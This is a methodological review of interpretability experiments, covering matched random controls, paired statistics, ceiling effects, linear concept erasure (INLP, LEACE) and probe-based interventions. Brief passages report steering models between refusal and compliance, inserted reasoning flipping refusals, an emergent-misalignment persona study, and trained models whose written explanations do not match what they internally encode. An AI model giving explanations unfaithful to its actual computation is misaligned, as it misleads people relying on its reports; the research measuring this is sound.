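When the intervention adds a vector, the control has to match its length. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a "harmfulness" direction first appeared to flip 23% of its replies between complying and refusing. In a later test at two vector lengths, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while random vectors of the same length had 95th percentile flip rates of 61% and 83%.

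Random directions can also be drawn to match how the hidden states typically vary. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) draws them from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the states. This control tests whether any typical direction would change the output, while a separate control with shuffled labels tests whether the fitting procedure alone would. Covariance matching fails when a few entries of the hidden state hold most of the variance. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single entry held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, which made random directions drawn this way almost parallel. The 95th percentile of the absolute cosine between two of them was 0.995, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3.

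In high dimensions, deleting a random direction is a weak control. The direction's squared overlap with *u* averages 1/*d* in *d* dimensions, so deleting one of 1,000 dimensions at random hardly ever matters. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, deleted directions from models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting small numbers of random directions had no effect. But in one model, deleting the directions for either of the two features that determine the right answer also changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Deleting the directions for the answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points in that model, but by 16.5 in another. When neither the chosen directions nor the random ones have an effect, we can't tell from the comparison whether the model doesn't use the feature or the deletion was ineffective.

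A planted effect of known size addresses that ambiguity. Suppose a new intervention leaves accuracy at 84%. The experimenter then runs the unit-noise intervention, which should lower accuracy to 76.0%, through the same pipeline. If the measured accuracy is still 84%, the pipeline can miss an eight-point drop, and the original null result is weak evidence that the new intervention has no effect. For this reason, *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes software for finding predictive features in DNA and RNA sequences, includes a shuffled-label run and a planted-signal run with every analysis. Researchers can also plant such controls in a real language model, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

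An experiment needs positive controls as well as null controls, since a method that rejects everything passes every null control. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) therefore reports how often a test accepts null candidates and how often it accepts genuine ones. One example tests simplified descriptions of physical systems, each of which should predict its own future. A description that maps every state to zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. When the test also required descriptions to preserve certain observable quantities, it rejected all 72 null candidates and accepted all 24 genuine descriptions in a set of constructed systems. It accepted only 17 of 24 when an algorithm estimated the descriptions from data.

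### Sampling error and paired comparisons

The standard error of an accuracy measured on *N* independent test items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 84% and there are 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.2 points, so about 95% of measurements fall within 2.3 points of the true accuracy. A measured 82% is therefore not enough to show that an intervention lowered the accuracy from 84%.

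When accuracies of 84.1% and 76.0% come from two separate test sets of 1,000 items, the difference is 8.1 points with a standard error of 1.8. Testing on the same items before and after adding noise reduces the standard error to 1.3. In this paired comparison, only items that exactly one of the two probes gets right contribute to the difference. Here the noise turns 13.2% of items from right to wrong and 5.1% from wrong to right, so the variance of the difference is (0.132 + 0.051 − 0.081²)/*N*.

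Pairing helps more when an intervention changes few results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point drop from 84.1% at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 5,500 items in each of two separate test sets. A paired test needs only about 1,000 items if the intervention switches the probe between right and wrong on 5% of them. In a purely synthetic experiment, extra test vectors take almost no effort to generate, so a small test set is hard to justify.

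When the hidden states come from a real model, the power calculation can show that more data would not help. Reblitz-Richardson used saved measurements to calculate, without running the model again, the smallest effect that a larger run could detect. For one comparison on Llama, no feasible sample size would have been enough, because the model was already refusing nearly every request.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) pairs every edited run of a language model with an unedited replay. In one replication, it estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping, resampling the test items with replacement 10,000 times. It names two primary comparisons in advance and uses a 97.5% interval for each, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%. It analyses a direction swap only if the swap and all four of its matched random controls were feasible, which prevents the experimenters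 from selecting convenient controls afterwards.

Adding test items does not reduce the variation between repetitions, because each seed gives a new training set and, if the experiment uses a network, new weights. In Truong's study, pairs of training runs shared their starting weights and their sequence of training examples, so the analysis counted each pair as one independent unit. Variation between seeds can be large. When Jiang deleted many directions from a small network trained to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, the network lost an average of 46% of its above-chance accuracy over four seeds, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

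Comparisons with random directions also have limited resolution. If *k* of *K* random directions have at least as large an effect as the chosen one, the permutation *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/(*K* + 1), so with 500 random directions it cannot fall below about 0.002.

### Dose-response curves and ceilings

A planted signal at a single strength may be too easy or too hard for the method, so the experimenter varies *m* and plots the result. In the Gaussian model, the best probe's accuracy is Φ(*m*). The effect of an intervention on accuracy need not grow with *m*. Adding unit noise along *u* lowers accuracy by 5.3 points at *m* = 0.5, 8.1 at *m* = 1, 5.6 at *m* = 2 and only 0.2 at *m* = 4, even though it divides the effective strength by √2 each time. The inverse of Φ converts accuracies back into strengths and shows this constant factor. With the noise, accuracy is 76.0% at *m* = 1 and 92.1% at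 *m* = 2, which correspond to strengths of 0.71 and 1.41.

The conversion is of little use close to 100%. At *m* = 4, the noise produces about two errors in 1,000 test items, and a small study could easily report that it does nothing. This is a ceiling effect. Reblitz-Richardson describes one in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Inserting incriminating reasoning made the model refuse seven out of seven harmless requests, while inserting exculpatory reasoning made it comply with none of seven harmful ones. It looked as if reasoning could push the model only towards refusal. But the model had been refusing the harmful requests firmly from the start, and with a graded series of insertions the strongest version changed six refusals out of ten. The original result was also weaker than it seemed. A common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit for zero successes in *N* trials at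 3/*N*, or 43% for seven trials. (The exact figure is 35%.)

Ceiling effects also make the choice of layer arbitrary. On the bracket task, Jiang's probes reached 100% accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so the layer chosen as best varied with the seed. In one four-layer network, it was sometimes the third layer and sometimes the fourth. Deleting the probe's direction reduced above-chance accuracy by 12–14% at one of these layers and had no effect at the other. Averaging over seeds made this difference between layers look like variation in the network. Jiang instead uses the earliest layer where probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

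A dose-response curve can also be used to find a detection limit. In Truong's study, the real measurements had not beaten their shuffled versions, and a planted signal could show how strong a real one would have had to be. When Truong added a known signal to the measurements at strengths 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, matching improved by 16%, 14%, 18%, 27%, 35% and 33%, respectively. About 20% of shuffled versions still matched the result at strength 0.5, but fewer than 2% did at strength 1, so the detection limit lies between those strengths. On a common scale, the relevant component of the real measurements was 7.7 times weaker than the signal at strength 1. The experiment is therefore evidence against a linear signal as strong as the planted one, but there could still be a weaker one.

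An effect that grows with the strength of an intervention still needs a matched control. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tested whether a language model could report that researchers had added a vector to its hidden states. At the first layer and the highest of five strengths, the injection raised the model's preference for answering "yes" to the question about the injection by 3.19 units. It raised that preference by 3.22 units on unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two increases had a correlation of 0.999 across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, because the injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

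The effect of an intervention also depends on its strength. Canby and colleagues measured how completely several methods changed BERT's representation of the subject's grammatical number, and how well they preserved that of the other noun in the sentence. With every method, strong enough settings damaged the other noun's number. The same method can therefore look precise but ineffective at a weak setting and effective but destructive at a strong one, so a test at a single setting can mislead.

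### Separate data for the intervention and the probe

Deleting *u* gives exactly 50% because the experimenter knows *u*. A method under test has to estimate it. Suppose it averages *y* · *h* over *N* fitting examples, half from each class, which gives half the difference between the class averages. The result is *m* · *u* plus noise with variance 1/*N* in each of the *d* entries. After the method deletes this estimated direction, the strength of the remaining signal is about

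*m* · √( (*d*/*N*) / (*m*² + *d*/*N*) )

With *d* = 1,000 and *N* = 10,000, erasing a signal of strength 1 leaves a remainder of 0.30, and erasing a signal of strength 2 leaves 0.31. In both cases, the best linear probe still reaches about 62% accuracy on new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the general rule that, after linear erasure of a strong signal, the squared size of the remaining difference between the class averages scales with *d*/*N* and not with the signal's original strength.

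On the fitting examples, however, the deletion makes the two class averages exactly equal. A logistic probe trained on those examples would learn zero weights and score 50%, and the experimenter would wrongly report complete erasure. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, point out that earlier erasure studies often used the same data to fit the erasure and train the probe. LEACE, a leading erasure method, is then certain to leave nothing that a linear probe can find. When they used three disjoint sets for the erasure, the probe and the test, they found that LEACE leaves readable information in unseen data. Canby and colleagues likewise use 40% of their data for the intervention, 40% for the probes that judge it and 20% for the test.

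A signal can be easy to detect even when its direction is still hard to estimate, a known result that *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) applies to the correction of hidden states. For example, with *m* = 0.5 and 1,000 fitting examples in 1,000 dimensions, the squared length of the estimated direction would be more than five standard deviations above the value expected without a signal, which is clear evidence that a signal exists. But deleting the estimated direction lowers the best attainable accuracy only from 69.1% to 67.3%.

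The probe needs enough training examples for the same reason. If its weights are the averages described above, its accuracy on new data at *m* = 1 is about Φ(1/√(1 + *d*/*N*)). In 1,000 dimensions, that is 83.0% with 10,000 training examples and 76.0% with 1,000. Refitting the probe on a tenth of the original data would therefore have almost the same effect on accuracy as adding unit noise to the signal.

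Related examples have to stay together in either the training set or the test set. Jiang assigns whole sequences to training or testing before splitting them into positions, because neighbouring positions share most of their input. A random split of positions would let the probe train on near-copies of its test items.

### What a planted-signal study should report

- The rule that generates the labels and the background, the number of dimensions, and the strength of the signal relative to the noise.
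- The best attainable accuracy before and after the intervention, where theory gives it, next to the measured values.
- The probe family, regularization and number of training examples.
- The accuracy of the frozen probe and of the refitted probe, as separate figures.
- The sizes of the sets for the intervention, the probe and the test, and the unit by which the experimenter split the data.
- The results with no signal, with shuffled labels, with matched random directions and with a planted effect of known size.
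- The paired difference with its interval, the number of seeds and the spread across them.
- The full dose-response curve, including strengths at which the method fails, and the smallest effect that the study could have detected.

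## Why disabling a probe does not show that the signal is gone

Suppose an experimenter trains a linear probe, projects its direction out of the hidden states and runs the same probe again. The probe's accuracy falls to 50% because the projection makes *w* · *h* zero for every input, so the probe gives every sentence the same label. This would happen even if a probe refitted to the projected states could still predict the property as well as before.

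If a frozen probe still gets 80%, some linear classifier can read the property at least that well, and a refitted probe with enough data will match it. A low score doesn't show that the signal is gone, because many changes that leave the signal intact also produce one. For example, adding the same large vector to every state can ruin a frozen probe, but a refitted probe returns to the old accuracy because no information was removed.

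### Two numbers with different amounts of noise

Let the hidden state consist of two numbers:

*h* = *y* · (1, 1) + *n*

where *y* is +1 or −1 and the two entries of *n* are independent normal noise with variances 1 and 4. Both numbers contain the signal at the same strength, but the second is noisier. The best linear probe weights each number by its signal divided by its noise variance, so its direction is (1, 0.25). Along that direction the signal is 1.25 and the noise variance is 1 + 0.25² · 4 = 1.25, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1.25/√1.25) = 86.8%.

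Projecting out (1, 0.25) leaves only the perpendicular direction, (−0.25, 1). Along this direction, the signal is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the noise variance is 0.25² + 4 = 4.06. The frozen probe has 50% accuracy, but a refitted probe gets Φ(0.75/2.02) = 64.5%.

Projecting out (1, 1) instead, the direction of the difference between the two class means, leaves only (1, −1). Along that direction the signal is 1 − 1 = 0 and the noise has the same distribution in both classes, so no linear or nonlinear probe can tell the classes apart. In the Gaussian protocol of the previous section, the noise had the same variance in every direction, so the best probe pointed along the signal, and removing the probe's direction also removed the signal.

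A network's later layers are also fixed readers, but they don't have to read the same direction as the probe. The table adds two imaginary later layers, one that uses the sign of the first number and one that uses the sign of the second.

| Projected out | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Layer using the first number | Layer using the second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.8% | 86.8% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
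| (1, 0.25), the probe's direction | 50% | 64.5% | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| (1, 1), the difference of means | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

After the probe's direction is removed, the layer that uses the first number does worse than chance, because the projection has reversed the signal in that number. The layer that uses the second number loses little accuracy. The altered states are the same in both cases and still contain a readable signal, so the size of the drop in task accuracy doesn't show whether the network needed the property.

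### Repeated projection and equal class means

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, repeatedly fits a new classifier and projects out its direction until no new classifier beats guessing the most common value. For a property with two values, each round deletes one dimension. In the example above, the second round deletes the direction (−0.25, 1) and every state becomes zero, even though one well-chosen projection would have removed the signal without destroying the whole state.

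*Null It Out* tested INLP on GloVe, a set of vectors that represent single words, using the 7,500 words most strongly associated with men, the 7,500 most strongly associated with women, and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier separated the male words from the female ones perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still got 85.0%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared its results with these and achieved similar protection against linear classifiers using mean projection, a single projection along the difference of class means. Mean projection also changed the nearest neighbours of other words less than INLP did.

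Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if all classes have the same mean, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss. They also proved that if the means differ, some linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant prediction. The first result holds because a linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, and with a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average output. The probe therefore cannot do better on the real states than it would if every state were at its class mean. If the means are the same, every state would then be at the same point, so the probe could only make a constant prediction.

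Many transformations make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear one that changes the states least in mean squared distance. It first rescales the data so that the variance is the same in every direction, then projects out the directions that correlate with the property, and finally undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values, this amounts to taking the best linear probe's reading and subtracting it along the difference of means. In the example, with *h*₁ and *h*₂ as the two numbers,

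*h*′ = *h* − (0.8*h*₁ + 0.2*h*₂) · (1, 1)

The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are the best probe's weights, rescaled to add up to one. The mean squared change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary projection along (1, 1). Both methods keep only the difference *h*₁ − *h*₂, so a refitted probe without a weight penalty could recover exactly the same information from either result. The smaller change matters only for components that use the result without being refitted, such as the rest of the network.

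A property can still be readable when its class means are equal. For example, the state (*a*, *b*) has equal class means for the property *ab*, so LEACE would leave it unchanged, but a small MLP can read the property perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that a linear score can also still rank examples informatively. Suppose the score is always 0 for singular subjects, while for plural subjects it is −1 three quarters of the time and +3 the rest. Both means are 0, but a random singular subject scores higher than a random plural one 75% of the time.

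Whether a signal seems to be gone also depends on which examples are examined. *Null It Out* points out that after gender is erased from a dataset of people in many professions, it can still be readable when only the nurses are examined. The paper addresses this by training each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

Erasing nonlinear information is harder than erasing linear information. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers fitted against one kind of nonlinear classifier tend to fail against others. They conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the state, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. In a planted-signal experiment on synthetic activations, the experimenter knows this and can regenerate the same states without the signal for comparison.

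### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether a language model needs a property to predict words. They erased the property from BERT's hidden states, ran the rest of the model on the altered states, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. One control deleted as many random directions as INLP had removed. Another gave the model the property's correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained its output layer, to see whether losing the property explained the drop in accuracy.

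Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly when they were visible in the input. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, meant removing 264 directions from its hidden states and lowered accuracy to 61.9%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Erasing the markers for where a phrase begins did not change accuracy, although a probe could read them with 85.1% accuracy against a baseline of 59.3%. Erasing grammatical dependency labels meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing random directions lowered it almost as far, to 12.3%.

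*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with three erasure methods. The table shows the results for fine-grained part-of-speech tags. Always guessing the most common tag gives 13.2% accuracy.

| Method | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy afterwards | Word prediction afterwards | Same number of random directions |
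|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0% | 94.1% | – |
| INLP | 765 | 10.8% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 16.7% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 16.3% | 71.0% | 94.0% |

All three methods brought the probe close to the baseline, but the apparent importance of the tags ranged from 23 to 80 points. In the INLP run, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones, so by the method's own standard that run is no evidence that BERT uses the tags, though the runs with mean projection and LEACE do provide such evidence. Returning the correct tags to the model also restored more of its performance after those two methods (96.8% in both cases) than after INLP (92.2%).

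The layer where a property seems to matter can change with the erasure method. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 coarse tags from BERT one layer at a time, INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. They also erased the tags at every layer of larger language models. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method called SAL. In theory, neither method leaves anything for a linear probe to find, so a refitted probe could not have revealed that SAL did much more collateral damage.

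A later layer can make an erased property readable again. Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse tags from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers above. Removing the tags from one of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' scores by only 6 to 13 points compared with the intact model, while removing them from a higher layer lowered the scores by 17 to 46 points. INLP deletes only what a linear classifier can use, and later layers can recompute the property from what remains. Refitting a probe at the edited layer therefore can't show that the rest of the network has lost the property.

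### Refitting the probe in small sequence models

Jiang tested systematically whether deleting a probe's direction removes the property, in *Refit the Probe* (June 2026). He used three artificial tasks whose correct answer is known at every position:

- In Parity, the model reports whether the number of ones so far in a binary string is odd.
- In S3, it keeps track of the order of three objects as they are rearranged, which has six possible values.
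- In Dyck-2, it reports how deeply the brackets are nested, from 0 to 10.

For each task he trained five kinds of network: a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which update a running state as they read the sequence. Each network had four layers and hidden states with 128 entries. He trained each of the 15 combinations of task and architecture with four random seeds, for a total of 60 networks.

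He trained a linear probe at the first layer where the answer became readable, projected out its direction and refitted the probe. In 58 of the 60 networks, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. Both exceptions were Mamba networks trained on Parity, and the probe lost much accuracy in only one of them. In the cases he checked, accuracy also recovered after he deleted every direction used by a multiclass probe. On Dyck-2, the models lost close to a third of their task accuracy when he deleted one direction, but the refitted probe lost none, much like the layer in the table that uses the first number.

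Jiang then ran INLP with a limit of 100 directions and deleted the resulting subspace while the network was running. For comparison, he deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The table gives the results for some of the networks, averaged over seeds. Task loss is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model lost.

| Task and network | Directions deleted | Refitted probe (chance) | Task loss | Task loss, random subspace |
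|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% (50%) | 97.2% | 0% |
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 65.6% (50%) | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9% (50%) | 96.5% | 0% |
| S3, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% (16.7%) | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| S3, transformer | 96 | 19.4% (16.7%) | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 100 | 31.4% (9.1%) | 93.2% | 58.6% |

For Parity and S3, Jiang reports that deleting a single direction reduced performance by 0% to 4.9%, while deleting the subspace reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations. Deleting random subspaces reduced it by at most 3.9%. The subspace result indicates that the networks used what the probe read, though many researchers would conclude the opposite from the single-direction result alone. However, the paper is inconsistent about the single-direction figures, as an appendix reports reductions on Parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for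 the transformer. If those figures are right, the single-direction test detected the effect but understated its size.

The strength of the evidence also varies between networks. In the Mamba-2 networks, the refitted probe was almost at chance when the task failed, as a test of necessity requires. In the LSTM trained on Parity, a refitted probe still read the answer with 86% accuracy after the deletion, although the model had lost nearly all its ability to give it. By Jiang's argument, a drop in performance while the property remains readable shows only that the network is sensitive to the deleted directions. He also matched the random subspaces to the erased ones in dimension but not in variance, as he had done for single directions. On Parity, a few directions account for most of the variance in the last layer, so erasing the chosen subspace may have removed much more of the state than erasing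 a random one did.

On Dyck-2, every combination reached the limit of 100 directions, and deleting 100 random directions out of 128 is also destructive. The comparison is fairer at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% when a random subspace was deleted. The LSTM lost 57% and 28% respectively, which is much weaker evidence.

Mamba's average loss on Parity was only 46% and varied widely between seeds. In one of its four networks, INLP needed to remove only 23 directions to bring a refitted probe down to 51.4%, yet the network solved the task as well as before. Since this was the last layer, the answer had to come from the altered states, which must still have contained the parity in a form that the linear probes missed. The entailment model tested by Rozanova and colleagues may be a similar case. Deleting one relevant feature lowered probe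 accuracy from 87.7% to 41.4% without disturbing the model. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removes too little when a feature has few values and the state has many dimensions, so they propose the opposite test, which keeps only the directions that INLP found and deletes the rest.

Jiang repeated the erasure in two language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on Parity and Dyck-2. On Parity, deleting up to 256 of the 768 dimensions removed 71% of Pythia's above-chance accuracy (standard deviation 35 points over four seeds) and 89% of Mamba's (19 points). Deleting random subspaces removed 2.4% and 1.3%, respectively. But the refitted probe fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 fine-tuned networks, so most of the erasures were incomplete. Jiang regards the measured losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure. That assumes accuracy fell because the networks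 lost the property, which an incomplete erasure can't confirm. On Dyck-2, even deleting random subspaces of the same size removed 42% of Pythia's above-chance accuracy.

In these larger models, deleting a probe's direction also did the most damage at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate. In Mamba-130M on Dyck-2, the probe was most accurate at the last of 24 layers (99.0%), but deleting its direction there reduced performance by 0.7%, compared with 46% for the same operation four layers earlier.

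Technical mistakes can make single-direction results still harder to interpret. Experimenters often standardise each entry of the hidden state before training a probe, and converting the probe's weights back to the original scale gives large weights to entries that barely vary. In Mamba-130M on Parity, the converted direction contained no more variance than a random one, so it is unsurprising that deleting it lowered performance by only 0.02%. Software can also save one vector for training the probe and alter a different one during the intervention. A Mamba block returns its output separately from the running total, and the hidden state after the block is their sum. A probe trained on the running total alone therefore misses that block's output, which is included in the vector being altered. Jiang found that the two vectors differed by 31% in relative size in the middle of the network and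 by more than 90% at either end.

### Completeness and selectivity

An erasure can also fail by changing other properties. Canby and colleagues scored their interventions on completeness, which measures how fully the intervention changed the target property, and selectivity, which measures how little it changed the others. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so a method that does nothing has zero reliability despite its perfect selectivity.

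For the erasure of a property with *k* values, completeness is

1 − *k*/(*k* − 1) · δ(*P*, uniform)

where *P* is the distribution over the values that a separate probe predicts from the altered state, and δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The score is 1 if the probe gives every value the same probability and 0 if it is certain of one. For interventions that replace one value with another, completeness is the probability that the probe gives to the new value.

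In the experiment on subjects and verbs described earlier, these are the scores for changing the subject's number in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erases the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Replaces the number, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
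| FGSM | Replaces the number, nonlinearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves each state to the desired side of their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. FGSM and two similar nonlinear methods were the most reliable in the first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. More reliable interventions generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. Canby and colleagues conclude that erasure may be a poor way to study what a model uses.

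That conclusion depends on frozen probes, which were never trained on altered states. Canby and colleagues recognise this problem. A sentence can have a plural subject instead of a singular one, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so a state with number erased is unlike anything the probe has seen. INLP's score of 0.33 means that the probe gave its preferred answer a probability of about 83% on average. It could have given the same confident answer for every sentence, in which case its accuracy would be 50% and the erasure might be complete. Refitting the probe on the altered states would settle whether the signal is still there.

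Canby and colleagues defend frozen probes by arguing that the aim is to explain an existing model, so what a retrained model could recover is irrelevant. The later layers, like the frozen probe, have indeed not adapted to the altered states. But completeness can be perfect even when the original value is fully recoverable. In the running example, subtracting 8*u* from every state moves the plural readings from around 2 to around −6 and the singular ones from around −2 to around −10. A frozen probe classifies them all as singular with near certainty, so completeness is close to 1, but a refitted probe separates the two groups as well as it did before.

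## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

An experimenter can also use the direction a probe finds to change the hidden state. The experimenter shifts the state along that direction until the probe's output changes to a different value, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether the network's output changes as it would if the property had changed. A probe that reads a property almost perfectly can still fail this test completely. The test shows whether writing a new value into a subspace has the right effect, whereas erasing the subspace tests whether the network depends on the information in it.

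### Accurate probes that change nothing

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran the test on a small transformer that other researchers had trained to predict the output of a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between states an observer cannot see and emits a symbol at each step. This one has three states and three symbols. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer has to track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, which is called a belief. Probability theory gives the correct belief for every sequence and the correct prediction for every belief, so the experimenters knew what a probe should read and what the network should output after any change of belief.

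The researchers fitted linear probes to the network's states on every sequence of one to eight symbols. Ordinary least squares (OLS) minimises only the squared error of the reading, while ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. To intervene, they made the smallest change to the state that moved the probe's reading to a chosen belief, then compared the network's prediction with the one that belief implies. Their reference was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions along which copying values between runs changes the output as theory predicts.

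They also tested Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They took the model's hidden state for one person and replaced the part along the probe's direction with the same part from another person's hidden state. If the direction carries the birth year, the model's predicted decade of birth should change to the second person's. All errors in the table are mean squared errors.

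| Task and method | Reading error | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, OLS | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Markov model, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Markov model, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | – |
| Birth year, OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Birth year, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Birth year, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | – |

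On the Markov model, the OLS probe's reading error was about 40 times smaller than the ridge probe's, but its error after the intervention was about 110 times larger. On birth years, intervening with the OLS probe was no better than not intervening, while the ridge probe and DAS roughly halved the error.

The cause is a known weakness of OLS. If we describe the hidden states by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, the probe's weight on each one is

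*c* / (*s*² + λ/*n*)

where *c* is the component's covariance with the property, *s*² is its variance and *n* is the number of examples. OLS is the case λ = 0, in which a tiny variance can turn a tiny covariance into a huge weight.

Suppose the property has variance 1 and the state has two uncorrelated components. The low-variance component has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 with the property, and the high-variance component has variance 4 and covariance 1.2. The OLS weights are 10 and 0.3, so the probe points almost exactly along the low-variance component, even though the high-variance one accounts for 36 of the 37 percentage points of variance that the probe explains. The smallest change to the state that raises the probe's reading by 1 moves the high-variance component by only 0.003, so the output of a network that relies on that component will hardly change. Ridge regression with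 λ/*n* = 1 gives weights of 0.001 and 0.24. The ridge probe explains slightly less of the variance (34.6%), but the smallest change that raises its reading by 1 moves the high-variance component by 4.2.

In the Markov network, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS on the 100 components that the OLS probe weighted most heavily in Llama, to check whether components with no effect on their own might have one in combination. They found no direction within those components that changed the output.

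Both networks use the property, since interventions with the ridge probe and DAS could change the output through it. If an intervention along one probe's direction fails, that is therefore evidence against the direction, not against the claim that the network uses the property.

Testing on new data would have exposed the problem in only one of the two cases. On held-out people, the OLS probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, above the ridge probe's 0.28. On held-out sequences from the Markov model, its error in reading beliefs was still less than a tenth of the ridge probe's. The reading error also can't identify the right penalty, which Emneby and colleagues chose by the error after intervention. The result supports penalising large weights, but a ridge probe tuned only for accuracy could still find the wrong direction. The theory covers only regression on continuous properties, whereas most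 probes are classifiers.

### Readable states and unrelated text

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained networks to make information readable by a probe. Their models process a written rationale and then output a claim that a computer program can check. A linear classifier predicts the program's verdict from the average hidden state over the rationale, and training adjusts both the classifier and the network to make this prediction accurate.

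In one experiment, GPT-2 had to state whether Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a given proof. The classifier, which read the rationale, was right on all 200 test examples, but the model's own claims were right only 64% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. In a version where the classifier read the whole sequence instead, 99% of the model's claims were right. Training a network to represent an answer in a form a classifier can read can therefore leave the network unable to state that answer reliably.

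A patching experiment with a two-layer transformer, on an artificial task with eight possible claims, gave a more encouraging result. The experimenters patched the rationale's hidden states from one sequence into a run on another with a different claim. Patching after the first layer switched the model's claim to the source sequence's in 73–89% of 64 pairs, depending on which text the classifier had read in training, compared with 31% in a model trained without the classifier's loss. Making the information readable also made the model rely on it more, although the experiment used only one random seed.

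The model trained without that loss also shows the opposite gap, using information that the classifier failed to read. In a run with the same amount of training, the classifier's accuracy on the model's rationale states was 8.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. But copying those states changed the claim in 31% of pairs, so they must have held some of the information. The below-chance score suggests that the classifier had never been fitted to those states, which is another reason to refit a probe before concluding that information is absent.

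Patching the rationale after the second layer had no effect in any model. No attention follows this last layer, so the rationale's states can no longer affect the position that produces the claim. Even a perfect probe score on those states would not be evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads.

In another experiment, the models described pieces of code. The classifier recovered twelve properties of the code, such as its running time, with an average accuracy of 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without the added loss. But the text the models wrote was about other algorithms. Given a sorting routine, one model produced the correct tags for running time and memory use, then wrote that the code adds up a list. In a repeat of the experiment, the explanations stated the correct running time in about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Increasing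 the weight of the classifier's loss by up to 10,000-fold did not improve the explanations.

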